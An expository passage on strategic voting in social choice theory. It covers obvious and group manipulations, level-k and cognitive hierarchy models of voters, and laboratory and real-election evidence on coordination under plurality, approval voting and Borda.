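Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a different test in 2020. They call a manipulation obvious if it improves either the best or the worst result the voter could get, considering everything the other voters might do. In the four-voter election, voter 1's best possible result is b and the worst is a, whether voter 1 votes sincerely or approves a and b, so the manipulation is not obvious.

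Doing well on one test doesn't imply doing well on the other. Yoshimura's status quo rule has no obvious manipulations, although its RAT-degree is only 1. Another of the paper's examples, a rule for three voters, has the highest possible degree, 2. It elects b if anyone names b, otherwise a if at least two people name a, and otherwise c. A voter who ranks the candidates a, b, c might get c from a sincere vote but can guarantee b by naming it, so the manipulation is obvious. The manipulation isn't safe, because if both other voters name a, it elects b instead of the voter's favourite, a.

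Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, extend the test to groups whose members can agree on their ballots. Many rules pass the test for single voters, who have little influence, but fail it for groups. Under plurality, the smallest group that can have an obvious manipulation is half the electorate, rounded up. For example, suppose three of five voters have different favourites and all rank c last. If they vote sincerely and the other two vote for c, c wins. If the three agree on any other candidate, that candidate is certain to win.

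With at least three voters and three candidates, every rule that always elects a majority favourite has an obvious manipulation for some group, except possibly when four voters choose among three candidates. Arribillaga and colleagues show that Borda has no obvious manipulation at that size. Slinko's Borda election also has four voters and three candidates. In it, two voters with the same ranking can each elect their favourite by manipulating alone, but if both manipulate, they elect their last choice.

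## Voters who reason only one or two steps ahead

Nash equilibrium assumes that voters correctly predict one another's ballots. The main alternative models assume instead that people think only a step or two ahead, suppose that everyone else thinks less far, and choose the best action given that belief, which is often wrong. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) surveys these models, which are meant mainly for games that people have had little chance to learn.

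### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Rosemarie Nagel, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed the level-k model in the mid-1990s. A level-0 player ignores the other players and follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. Each player above level 0 therefore believes that everyone else is exactly one level lower.

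In one of the games Nagel studied, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is about 50, so a level-1 player names 33 and a level-2 player names 22. In the only equilibrium, everyone names 0.

Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model in 2004, in which a level-k player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. Levels in the population usually follow a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average level, τ. Level-0 and level-1 players then occur in the ratio 1 to τ. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the number game, this player expects an average of 40 and so names 27 instead of 22.

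### The four-voter election at different levels

Elkind and colleagues adapted the cognitive hierarchy model to voting. Their level-0 voters vote sincerely, because a sincere ballot is the obvious choice for someone who doesn't consider how others will vote. A level-1 voter assumes that everyone else votes sincerely and casts the ballot that would give the result they like best, voting sincerely if no other ballot would improve the result.

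In the four-voter election under 2-approval, voters 3 and 4 vote sincerely at either level. If voters 1 and 2 are both at level 0, c wins. If one is at level 0 and the other at level 1, b wins. If both are at level 1, they manipulate and elect a, their last choice. No equilibrium produces that result when only manipulators are players. It happens here because each voter responds sensibly to the mistaken belief that the other will vote sincerely.

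In the classic level-k model, a level-2 voter expects the other voter to manipulate and so votes sincerely. A level-3 voter expects a sincere ballot and so manipulates. The pattern continues, so only voters at odd levels manipulate. In the number game, each extra step brings a player closer to the equilibrium, but here each step only switches voters 1 and 2 between manipulating and voting sincerely. If their levels are independent draws from the same population, b wins at most half the time.

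The original cognitive hierarchy model also gives a definite answer if the voters have utilities. Let c be worth x to voters 1 and 2, as before. A level-2 voter thinks that the other manipulates with probability τ/(1 + τ), where τ is the average level. The level-2 voter should manipulate only if this probability is below (1 − x)/(2 − x), the threshold for a voter who weighs probabilities, which requires τ to be less than 1 − x. *Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2023) gives 1 to 1.5 as the usual range for τ in experiments. In that range, a level-2 voter votes sincerely however little they like c.

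### Level-2 strategies without numbers

Elkind and colleagues chose the cognitive hierarchy model over the classic level-k model because a level-2 voter in the level-k model believes that everyone else is at level 1, which leaves no room for ideological voters. They dropped the Poisson distribution because they saw no reason for voters' levels to follow any particular distribution. They also had only rankings to work with, and without probabilities or utilities a level-2 voter can't calculate an average result for each ballot.

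The voter can still compare two ballots case by case. In their model, a level-2 voter expects every other manipulator to cast either a sincere ballot or a level-1 ballot, and has no view about which is more likely. The voter expects everyone else to vote sincerely. Sometimes the voter can also rule out particular level-1 ballots, for example because the others are unlikely to change more than they need to. Elkind and colleagues then define two kinds of ballot:

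- A level-2 strategy is a ballot that no other ballot weakly dominates, given what the voter thinks the others might do.
- An improving strategy is a ballot that weakly dominates the sincere one, so it is a safe vote that sometimes helps.

In the four-voter election, voter 1 does better with the sincere ballot if voter 2 manipulates, and with the manipulative ballot if voter 2 is sincere. Both ballots are therefore level-2 strategies, and neither is an improving strategy. The third ballot, which approves a and c, is not a level-2 strategy because the sincere ballot weakly dominates it.

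A voter has an improving strategy exactly when sincere voting is not a level-2 strategy. An improving strategy need not be manipulative in the usual sense, because a voter can also do better than voting sincerely by blocking someone else's manipulation.

### An election with three reasonable first choices

A ballot can pass the level-2 test even if it usually does badly. Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with a plurality election in which ties go to the alphabetically first candidate:

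| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | b | c | d |
| Second choice | b | d | b | c |
| Third choice | c | a | a | a |
| Fourth choice | d | c | d | b |

If everyone votes sincerely, a wins the four-way tie. Each of the other three voters would rather elect their second choice, and each can do so alone. Suppose that voter 1 is at level 2. The table gives the winner for each of voter 1's ballots:

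| Who else manipulates | Voter 1 votes a | Voter 1 votes b | Voter 1 votes c | Voter 1 votes d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | a | b | c | d |
| Voter 2 | d | d | c | d |
| Voter 3 | b | b | b | b |
| Voter 4 | c | b | c | c |
| Voters 2 and 3 | d | b | d | d |
| Voters 2 and 4 | c | c | c | c |
| Voters 3 and 4 | b | b | b | b |
| All three | a | b | c | d |

Voting for a is best for voter 1 if nobody else manipulates, voting for b is best if only voter 4 does, and voting for c is best if only voter 2 does. All three are therefore level-2 strategies. If the others vote sincerely, voting for c elects voter 1's third choice instead of their favourite, and it beats voting for b in only one case out of eight.

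The model rules out only a vote for d, voter 1's last choice, and ordinary weak dominance already rules that out without any assumption about levels of reasoning. Adding probabilities and utilities would narrow the choice further. If the eight cases are equally likely and voter 1's utilities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from first choice to last, the average utility is 0.54 from voting for b, 0.50 from voting for a and 0.38 from voting for c.

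In other elections the model does rule out sincere voting. In another of their plurality examples, five candidates have one vote each, and ties go to w, d, c, b, a in that order. Voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, d, w, c. Voter 2 might switch from b to c, and voter 3 might switch from c to d:

| Who else manipulates | Voter 1 votes a (sincere) | Voter 1 votes b | Voter 1 votes d |
|---|---|---|---|
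| Nobody | w | b | d |
| Voter 2 | c | c | d |
| Voter 3 | d | d | d |
| Both | d | d | d |

For voter 1, voting for b or d is never worse than voting sincerely and is sometimes better, so both are improving strategies. But voter 1 can't tell from the rankings which to use, because b is better if nobody else manipulates and d is better if voter 2 is the only other voter who manipulates.

Occasionally one ballot is best in every case. Elkind and colleagues describe a 2-approval election with seven voters in which a, b, c and d have two points each and a wins the tie alphabetically. Voter 1's top two choices have no chance, and the next three are b, c and d, in that order. One of b's two supporters might switch to c, and the other might switch to d. Voter 1 should approve b and c instead of the top two. Approving b elects b if nobody else manipulates, and approving c as well prevents a win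 for d if only the second supporter switches. A level-1 voter would see no need to approve c.

### How hard the second step is to calculate

A level-1 voter assumes that everyone else votes sincerely, and so has only one set of other ballots to consider. This makes the calculation easy under k-approval for every k. A level-2 voter has to consider every combination of ballots that the other manipulators might cast, which means over a billion combinations if there are 30 of them with two possible ballots each.

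Under plurality, a voter can avoid checking every combination of the others' ballots. To find out whether one ballot ever beats another, the voter checks whether the others could produce scores that would make it do so. Each other manipulator effectively has only two ballots, so this can be treated as a network-flow problem in which each voter sends one unit to one of two candidates, and each candidate can receive only a limited number of units. Standard algorithms solve such problems quickly. The voter has to repeat the check for each possible winning score and each pair of winners, but the number of repetitions stays manageable.

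The same method works for 2-approval if the other manipulators change as little as possible. Each voter now sends two units. A demoter sends one to their favourite and the other to the current winner or a replacement. A promoter chooses two candidates from among their two sincere choices and the one they want to elect, and sends one unit to each. The method fails if promoters may replace both sincere choices with the candidate they want to elect and an extra one. The network would then also allow a ballot that includes the extra candidate but not the one the promoter wants to elect, which no level-1 voter would cast. Elkind and colleagues don't know whether another fast method exists for that case.

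Under 3-approval, a demoter may have to drop both their second and third choices to elect their favourite. Dropping only one would achieve nothing, so the two units must move together, and it isn't clear how to build that condition into a network. Elkind and colleagues conjecture that finding a level-2 strategy under 3-approval is hard, even if the other manipulators change as little as possible, but they have neither proved this nor found a fast method. The journal version, *Cognitive hierarchy and voting manipulation in k-approval voting* (Elkind, Grandi and colleagues, 2020), also covers only k = 1, k = 2 and k ≥ 4.

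For k of 4 or more, it is NP-hard to decide whether a ballot is a level-2 strategy and coNP-hard to decide whether it is an improving one. The proof for level-2 strategies uses the same puzzle about covering every element exactly once as the result on safe votes. The voter can approve p, whom they want to elect, either as the only serious candidate on their ballot or together with a less welcome one, c. Approving p alone is better only if the sets of the manipulators who act cover every element exactly once. To know whether approving p alone is ever sensible, the voter therefore has to work out whether such a cover is possible.

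In this construction the other manipulators replace all four of their sincere choices, so the problem might be easier if they changed as little as possible. The result is still awkward for a model of limited reasoning. Elkind and colleagues turned to the model partly because equilibrium reasoning is too complex for most elections, yet in some elections no known fast method can work out even the second step. A few voters can check every case by hand, but a larger group would need a rule of thumb, which the model doesn't include.

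### How far people reason in experiments

Most experiments place people at level 1 or level 2. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, cite a 1997 study by John Duffy and Nagel of a game similar to the number-guessing game. At first, 73% of players in that study were at level 1 or 2, and fewer than 5% were at level 3.

Gill and Rosokha had 394 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each one, the students chose one of ten strategies, and in the first and last they also said how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy. The researchers then checked which level fitted both the choice and the beliefs:

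| | Only level 1 | Only level 2 | Either level | Neither level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 14.7% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 30.7% |
| Last game | 7.6% | 32.7% | 25.6% | 34.1% |

Students moved towards level 2 with experience. But about a third fitted neither level, even though the researchers chose the error allowance that maximised the share fitting exactly one level.

Çelebi and Penczynski studied depth of reasoning in juries of three or six that voted on whether an urn was red or blue. The jury chose red only if every juror voted red. Each juror saw one ball, which matched the urn's colour with probability 2/3. In their model, a level-0 juror ignores the ball and a level-1 juror votes for its colour. A level-2 juror always votes red, because one blue vote is enough for the jury to choose blue, and the others will probably cast one if the urn is blue. A level-3 juror votes for the colour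 of the ball again. The levels alternate, as they do for voters 1 and 2 in the classic model.

The researchers could not tell level 1 from level 3 by the votes alone, so they paired up the 96 students and had each write to their partner to justify a suggested vote. Two assistants read the messages and agreed on a level for about two-thirds of the 744 decisions. They placed 21% at level 0, 49% at level 1, 29% at level 2 and 2% at level 3. The average level was 1.23 in juries of three and 1.00 in juries of six, where voters have more to work out.

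The 21% at level 0 in this experiment are students who gave no relevant reason for their choice, such as one who admitted to not having a clue. A juror who simply reports what they saw is at level 1, so the 21% is not an estimate of how many people vote sincerely.

*Examining Monotonicity and Saliency Using Level-k Reasoning in a Voting Game* (Bassi and Williams, 2014) used sincere voting as level 0 before Elkind and colleagues described their own work as the first attempt to apply these ideas to voting. Groups of five students voted for green or red. Each student preferred one colour but earned more by voting for whichever colour won. Students at level 1 and above therefore vote for the colour that most of the group prefers.

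When students knew everyone's preferred colour, 78% of their votes matched this prediction if their pay didn't depend on the result, and over 96% did if it did. When they knew the preferences of only two of the other four, 61% matched without such pay, 76% with the usual amount and 87% with double that amount. These results show that people reason less well in harder problems and try harder for more money, but not that they use levels, because everyone voting for the majority's colour is also an equilibrium. Reasoning beyond one step wouldn't change these students' votes because they all want to vote the same way, whereas voters 1 and 2 need to vote differently from each other.

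The voting rule matters too. Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared plurality, approval voting and Borda in the laboratory. People gave the best response most often under plurality, and also voted sincerely most often. Under Borda they departed furthest from sincere voting but did not find the best response. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* reports similar behavior in experiments, where people voted strategically when the calculation was fairly easy and otherwise relied on rules of thumb or voted sincerely.

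Many people struggle even with the first step. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, found that 50% to 80% of participants, depending on the version of the experiment, failed to vote strategically, even with experience and hints. Participants mainly had trouble drawing conclusions from events that had not happened, such as the others' votes being evenly split.

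### Sincere voters in Florida

In most applications, level-1 players assume that others are at level 0, but estimates of the number of actual level-0 players are usually close to zero. Elkind and colleagues argue that elections are different because many real voters are ideological. They cite Florida in 2000, where Nader received far more votes than Bush's winning margin, and say that every strategic voter in such a close election should have chosen Bush or Gore.

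Many of those people may well have been ideological, but under the model's definitions a vote for Nader doesn't show that someone is at level 0. No single voter could have overturned a margin of 537 votes, and a level-1 voter who can't change the winner votes sincerely, so Nader's supporters would have voted for him at level 1 as well. A level-2 voter would therefore expect everyone else to be sincere. Every ballot would then give the same result and none would dominate another, so level 2 doesn't rule out any ballot. The model is better suited to committees than to states. For large electorates, Slinko and White's groups of like-minded voters are more useful.

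### Stopping at level 2

Elkind and colleagues consider reasoning only up to level 2 because very few voters seem capable of going further. The jury experiment supports this, since only 2% of participants reasoned at level 3. However, the students who played 25 prisoner's dilemmas reached higher levels with practice.

In the four-voter election, reasoning beyond level 2 makes no difference. At level 2, voters 1 and 2 might each cast either of two ballots, while voters 3 and 4 should still vote sincerely. At level 3, voters 1 and 2 therefore face the same cases and again can't choose between their two ballots. Under the classic level-k model, by contrast, each extra level reverses the prediction.

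### Telling the levels apart

A ballot often doesn't reveal the voter's level of reasoning. In the four-voter election, a sincere ballot from voter 1 is consistent with level 0 or level 2, and a manipulative ballot is consistent with level 1 or level 2. Two level-2 voters could therefore produce any of the three possible winners. To test the model, researchers would have to measure what voters expect of one another, as Gill and Rosokha did for the prisoner's dilemma.

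Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, examine how much such models can predict when players' beliefs about each other's levels of reasoning are unknown. They assume only that each player believes the other is at a lower level. If level-0 players may follow any rule, and players may hold any belief about how common the lower levels are, the theory rules out only dominated actions. The voting model fixes how level-0 voters behave but leaves beliefs about the levels open, so it predicts little for voters 1 and 2.

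Liu and Ziegler also point out that a person's level can mean two things. Voter 1 might be unable to reason past the first step, or might be able to but think that voter 2 always votes sincerely. Voter 1 would manipulate in the same way in either case. But if voter 1 learned that voter 2 was about to manipulate too, a voter 1 who had only misjudged voter 2 would have reason to vote sincerely, while one who could not reason further might still manipulate.

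## Evidence from laboratory votes and public elections

One or two voters can change the winner on a small committee, but almost nobody can in a public election, where millions of people may have to coordinate to change the result. Researchers usually study this coordination problem through a case called the divided majority. Most voters prefer both A and B to C but disagree about which of the two is better, and C has enough supporters to win if the majority splits its vote.

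Jean-Charles de Borda raised this case in 1770 as an objection to plurality, and proposed his own rule as a remedy. The case is a larger version of the plurality election in which voter 1 wants a, voter 2 wants b, and c wins unless exactly one of them votes for the other's candidate.

### Voting on the chance of a tie

Nash equilibrium alone predicts very little in an electorate of this size, because any combination of ballots that gives the leader a margin of at least three votes is an equilibrium. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) proposes a stricter condition. Each voter estimates how likely each pair of candidates is to be in a close race for first place, then casts the ballot with the highest expected gain from deciding such a race. The ballots form a voting equilibrium if the result is consistent with the beliefs that led to it. At least one such equilibrium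 always exists.

The theory treats three-way ties as too rare to matter. Let p(AC) be the chance of a tie between A and C, and let u(A) be the voter's utility if A wins. Under plurality, a vote for A is worth

p(AB) × [u(A) − u(B)] + p(AC) × [u(A) − u(C)],

and the value of a vote for B has the same form with A and B exchanged.

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, applied the theory to groups of 14 people whom they paid according to the winner:

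| Role | Number in each group | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters | 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| B's supporters | 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| C's supporters | 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

If one of A's supporters thinks A and B have no chance of tying for first place, a vote for A is worth 1.30 × p(AC) and a vote for B is worth 0.90 × p(BC). The voter should then switch to B if B is more than 1.44 times as likely as A to be tied with C.

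Under plurality there are three voting equilibria:

| What the majority does | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight back A | 8 | 0 | 6 | A |
| All eight back B | 0 | 8 | 6 | B |
| Everyone votes sincerely | 4 | 4 | 6 | C |

In the first equilibrium, everyone expects a race between A and C, so B's supporters see no point in voting for B. The second is the same with A and B exchanged. In the third, A and B are equally likely to catch C, so nobody has a reason to abandon their favourite, and C wins despite being the majority's last choice.

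The first two equilibria are extreme cases of Duverger's law. The political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in the 1950s that plurality elections favour a two-party system, partly because voters desert candidates who seem to have no chance. He expected only a tendency, whereas in these equilibria the third candidate gets no votes.

The third equilibrium is odder when A and B are not equally popular. If 60% of the majority prefer A, A and B can be equally likely to catch C only if they get the same number of votes, so one in six of A's supporters must vote for B, the less popular candidate. Mark Fey argued in 1997 that this equilibrium is unstable, so voters are unlikely to settle on it.

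Bouton and Ogden (2017), in *Ethical Voting in Multicandidate Elections*, object that if voters consider only how their vote could make or break a tie, almost any candidate can be a serious contender in some equilibrium, including one whom every voter ranks below another candidate. They also object that in large electorates the theory ignores how strongly people feel, although surveys suggest that this matters.

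### New York, 1970

In the 1970 election for a US Senate seat in New York, two liberals, Charles Goodell and Richard Ottinger, ran against a conservative, James Buckley. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, gives the votes:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| James Buckley | 2,288,190 | 38.82% |
| Richard Ottinger | 2,171,232 | 36.84% |
| Charles Goodell | 1,434,472 | 24.34% |

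Ottinger and Goodell, the two liberal candidates, received 3,605,704 votes between them. Either could have beaten Buckley with about 63.5% of those votes. Ottinger got 60.2%, and would have won if about 8% of Goodell's voters had switched to him.

The ballots were an ordinary Nash equilibrium, since no single voter could overturn a margin of nearly 117,000 votes. But they don't fit any of the voting equilibria, because Goodell kept about 40% of the liberal vote and the two liberals did not tie.

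Myatt traces the mismatch to the assumption that everybody knows how support divides between the challengers. If all liberals know that Ottinger is ahead of Goodell, then any tie with Buckley will almost certainly involve Ottinger, and every liberal should vote for Ottinger. In Myatt's model, voters instead know their own preferences and pick up private hints about everyone else's, for example from conversations. A liberal should vote for Goodell if

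u(Goodell) × Pr(Goodell is one vote short) > u(Ottinger) × Pr(Ottinger is one vote short),

where a win for Buckley is worth 0.

Myatt considers only cases where all voters use the same strategy, good news about a candidate makes them more likely to vote for that candidate, and both challengers get some support. In a large electorate, exactly one equilibrium meets these conditions. The first condition resembles the symmetry requirement that singled out the mixed equilibrium for voters 1 and 2. Without such restrictions, there are again many equilibria.

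### Why expecting others to switch makes voters more cautious

In Myatt's equilibrium the liberals coordinate only partly, because the more they expect others to switch, the less reason they have to switch themselves. As an example using Myatt's formulas, suppose each liberal judges the race from the preferences of ten people, including themselves. Suppose also that if the liberals were evenly divided, half of them would value their favourite at least about twice as much as the other liberal candidate. Now suppose a Goodell supporter estimates from their sample that 60% of liberals prefer Ottinger.

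- If all the other liberals vote sincerely, Ottinger can get 63.5% of the liberal vote only if 63.5% prefer him, and Goodell can do so only if 36.5% prefer Ottinger. The first is much more likely, so the voter should switch to Ottinger unless they value Goodell at least 5.7 times as much.
- In equilibrium others switch too, so Ottinger gets 63.5% of the vote if only 55.5% prefer him, and Goodell does if 44.5% prefer Ottinger. These two possibilities are closer together and so more nearly equal in likelihood. The voter should now switch only if they value Goodell less than about twice as much as Ottinger.

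Voters 1 and 2 are in a similar position under 2-approval. The more likely one is to manipulate, the less reason the other has to do so.

Partial coordination still changes results. With the same assumptions, the equilibrium shares are:

| Liberals who prefer Ottinger | Liberals who vote for Ottinger | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Buckley | Buckley |
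| 55% | 62% | Buckley | Buckley |
| 60% | 73% | Buckley | Ottinger |
| 65% | 83% | Ottinger | Ottinger |

Some voters switch in the wrong direction because their sample misleads them. If 60% of liberals prefer Ottinger, a sample of ten people identifies the more popular candidate 79% of the time, and reaching 95% takes a sample of 42.

On these assumptions, Ottinger's 60.2% of the liberal vote is consistent with about 54% of liberals preferring him. It is also consistent with 60.2% preferring him and everybody voting sincerely. Vote totals can rule out full coordination but can't show how much partial coordination took place.

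Public and private information affect voting differently. Myatt shows that if a public poll is precise enough relative to voters' private information, voters who keep revising their choices all end up behind the same challenger, even though the poll contains error. Such polls can be rare at the local level. During the United Kingdom's 1997 general election, pollsters published only 29 single-constituency polls, covering 26 of the 659 seats.

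In a working paper with the same title, Myatt (2004) fitted the model to that election, in which many voters wanted to remove the Conservatives and had to choose between Labour and the Liberal Democrats. The fit suggests that the Conservatives lost nearly 50 seats because of strategic voting. That figure depends on the model being right, because nobody observed how people would have voted without strategic voting.

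Bouton and Ogden reduce the number of equilibria differently, by assuming that voters follow whatever rule would be best for the group that shares their preferences, as if each group cast its votes together. Under this assumption, sincere voting and full coordination are never both equilibria of the same election. Sincere voting is more likely to be the equilibrium when C is weaker, when A and B have similar support, and when the majority cares more about which of A and B wins than about beating C. But if C is a serious threat and the majority is evenly divided, backing A and backing B can both be equilibria, and the theory again doesn't predict which will occur.

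### Polls and shared history in the laboratory

Forsythe and colleagues ran laboratory elections in which a majority was evenly divided between two candidates and a minority backed a third, C. They told everyone what each type of voter would earn, so preferences were common knowledge. Under plurality, sincere voting would always elect C.

Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, tested what helps a majority to coordinate. The minority's candidate, C, won significantly less often when the group held a poll first. After a poll, the winner was usually whichever of the majority's two candidates was listed first on the poll and the ballot, although payments did not depend on the order of names. Ballot order seems to have worked as a focal point. Groups that stayed together for a series of elections could also use earlier results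 to coordinate. Kuzmics and Rodenburger used data from this experiment in their analysis of risk aversion.

The 1996 experiment kept each group of 14 together for eight elections before reshuffling it. It ran 288 elections over six sessions of 28 people, one with polls and one without for each of plurality, approval voting and Borda. The incentive to switch was almost the same as in the earlier experiment. The extra payment over C was 1.44 times as large for a voter's favourite as for their second choice, compared with 1.43 times before.

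Under plurality without polls, C won 26% of the elections, counting a tie as a fraction of a win. In three of the six groups, one of the majority's candidates pulled ahead early and won every later election. The other three show how fragile this was:

- In one group, two people kept voting for the trailing majority candidate, and the leading one tied with C in each of the last six elections.
- In another, several of C's supporters voted for the trailing majority candidate in the fifth election. This encouraged some of that candidate's real supporters to return, and C tied for first place in the next two elections.
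- In the last group, one of C's supporters tried the same trick with less success.

C's supporters in the second group had worked out that they could break up the majority by voting against their own candidate. A theory that assumes they vote sincerely would not predict this.

With a poll before each election, C's share of plurality wins fell to 20%. In 44 polls, one of the majority's two candidates, A or B, led the other, and that candidate won or tied for first place in 41 of the elections that followed. A and B were level in the other four polls, after which C won three elections and tied for first place in the fourth. So the majority's voters used the poll to decide whom to support, and they failed to coordinate when it showed A and B level.

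Two of the six groups with polls learned to elect A and B alternately, as Bhaskar's analysis of repeated games would predict.

Over the series, most ballots came to fit a single equilibrium, but groups differed in which one they reached, so the theory predicted the kind of result much better than it predicted the winner.

### Too many manipulators under Borda

Borda produced a different problem in the same experiment. Suppose C's supporters divide their second-place points evenly between A and B, while some of the majority give theirs to C instead of to their second choice, to hurt their favourite's main rival:

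| Majority voters who give a point to C | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 12 | A or B, at random |
| One supporter of A | 15 | 14 | 13 | A |
| One supporter of each | 14 | 14 | 14 | Any of the three, at random |
| Two supporters of each | 13 | 13 | 16 | C |
| All eight | 11 | 11 | 20 | C |

If one supporter of A and one supporter of B both consider this, they are playing a game of chicken. If neither does it, each earns $1.40 on average. If only one does, that voter earns $1.60 and the other $1.20. If both do, each averages $1.03.

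Sincere ballots can never elect C under Borda with these payments, but C won about one election in ten. Myerson and Weber's theory has only one equilibrium here, a close race between all three candidates, and the results were close:

| Rule | C's wins without polls | C's wins with polls | Average gap between second and third place, all elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26% | 20% | 24 points |
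| Approval | 19% | 15% | 6 points |
| Borda | 10% | 11% | 5 points |

Insincere voting therefore helped the majority under plurality, where sincere ballots would have elected C every time, and sometimes hurt it under Borda. The differences in how often C won are only marginally significant, but the differences in the gap are clear. Under plurality, the gap widened to 31 points by the last election of each series as voters stopped voting for the third candidate.

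Under the other two rules, voters tended to react to polls in ways that made the polls wrong. C led nine of the Borda polls but won or tied only one of the elections that followed. Voters who saw that C was a threat stopped giving C points.

### Later experiments

Duverger also claimed that voters coordinate less when the two leading candidates go into a run-off, since a first-round vote for a weaker favourite does less damage. Bouton, Gallego and colleagues tested this with a divided majority in *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, and found similar levels of coordination under plurality and majority run-off, even in elections where sincere voting was an equilibrium only under the run-off rule. They conclude that people's wish to coordinate is not entirely rational. Field evidence is mixed. Bouton and Ogden cite a study of Brazil that found votes more concentrated under plurality than under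 run-offs, and a study of Italy that did not.

Sometimes the majority disagrees only because its members have different information about which candidate is better. *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* shows that plurality voting has two types of equilibrium in this case. In the first, voters follow their own information, which splits the vote but shows which candidate the majority should prefer. In the second, they coordinate and lose that information. Both types appeared in the laboratory.

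In *Information and Strategic Voting*, Tyszler and Schram studied three-candidate plurality elections without a fixed majority, in which each candidate starts with a similar chance. They varied what voters knew about one another's preferences and how much a second choice was worth. Their data fitted quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes, and expect the same of others. Like Nash equilibrium, this model assumes that expectations are right on average, but it doesn't assume that everyone always casts a best response.

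Complicated voting rules don't necessarily make people vote sincerely. Under instant run-off voting, voters rank the candidates, and the count eliminates the weakest candidates one at a time and transfers their votes. Supporters often argue that people will vote sincerely because nobody could work out how to manipulate it. Dellis and Kröger (2024) found in a laboratory experiment that complexity did hinder strategic voting, but that voters tended to fall back on a rule of thumb instead of ranking the candidates sincerely.

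### Four people choosing a leader

Most of these experiments assign preferences by paying people. In May 2026, Ian Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed elections in which people had their own preferences. Their paper, *Nash without Numbers*, first defines a best response using rankings alone, because nobody had measured utilities.

The definition treats a player's decision as an election among their own actions. For each combination of actions that the other players might take, the player ranks their own actions by the result. Each ranking becomes a ballot, weighted by the probability of that combination. A voting rule then picks the winning action, which is the best response. The players are in equilibrium if each of them uses only winning actions. Such an equilibrium always exists if the rule is smooth enough, as Borda is.

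For voters 1 and 2 in the 2-approval election, the definition gives a different answer from the usual one. Voter 1 prefers to manipulate if voter 2 is sincere, and to vote sincerely if voter 2 manipulates. With two options, a majority of the weight decides, so voter 1 should manipulate if voter 2 does so less than half the time. In the mixed equilibrium, each voter therefore manipulates half the time, and b wins half the time, while a and c each win a quarter of the time.

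In the usual mixed equilibrium they manipulate less often than that. This is because the new definition compares ballots separately in each case. In both cases a wrong choice by voter 1 prevents b from winning, but it elects c in one case and a in the other. Voter 1 ranks a below c, but the new definition does not use this information.

The data came from an online version of the Lost at Sea task. Groups of four discussed a problem and then chose one member to take a quiz, and that person's score determined everyone's pay. Each person rated how much they wanted to lead, from 0 to 10, and ranked the other three. The two people with the highest ratings became candidates, with ties broken at random, and the other two people's rankings decided between them. Each person could therefore choose among 66 combinations of a rating and a ranking. Everyone also reported separately whom they would like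 to see elected, with themselves as an option.

The researchers had data on 115 elections with 460 participants. In about 30% of the elections, nobody could have got a result they preferred by changing only their own score and ranking. To compare actions whose results depended on chance, the researchers used maximal lotteries, a rule that picks the action that beats every other one head to head, or a lottery among the actions if no such action exists.

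In one of the elections that was not in equilibrium, the participants were called Koala, Lion, Chicken and Pig. Koala stated a strong wish to lead, became a candidate alongside Lion, and won the votes of both Chicken and Pig. But Koala had ranked Koala third as leader, behind Lion and Chicken. If Koala had stated a weak wish to lead, Lion and Chicken would have been the candidates, with one vote each and an even chance of winning.

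This example shows why the 30% is hard to interpret. Koala may have volunteered out of politeness or misunderstood a question, and the data don't show which. The test also requires each person's choice to be the best response to what the others actually did, although nobody could see the others' scores before choosing. Someone who made a sensible guess that turned out wrong therefore counts as having an incentive to change.

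The instructions also told participants, correctly, that ranking the others honestly was in everyone's interest. A ranking only decides between two candidates, so an honest one can't do worse, although the researchers list reordering one's ranking as a way to manipulate. The only useful manipulation was to misstate one's wish to lead, which is quite different from approving a disliked candidate to hurt a rival.

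The count may also contain errors. The researchers' method also flagged Chicken as having a better choice in the same election, but they explain that this was a mistake caused by estimating from a limited number of random draws. If the overall figure was estimated the same way, the true share in equilibrium could be higher.

In the four-voter 2-approval election, 16 of the 81 combinations of ballots are equilibria, so people who filled in their ballots at random would reach one about 20% of the time. Without a similar figure for the leader elections, we can't tell how much of the 30% equilibrium rate there comes from people reasoning about one another. The analysis does show that groups of four who had just talked to each other often ended up with a result that one member could have improved for themselves by changing only their own ballot.

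### How many voters vote strategically

Estimates of strategic voting in real elections differ widely because they measure different things. Bouton and Ogden collect two kinds of estimate. Studies that compare people's votes with their stated preferences find that 3% to 17% voted for someone other than their favourite. Other studies estimate how many people would do so if it could help, and their figures range from 40% to 85%.

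Many voters can be strategic even if few abandon their favourite. Most people's favourite is one of the two leading candidates, so they vote sincerely whether or not they are strategic. If three candidates have 45%, 40% and 15% support, only the third candidate's supporters have a clear reason to switch. If 60% of them are strategic, 9% of all voters abandon their favourite.

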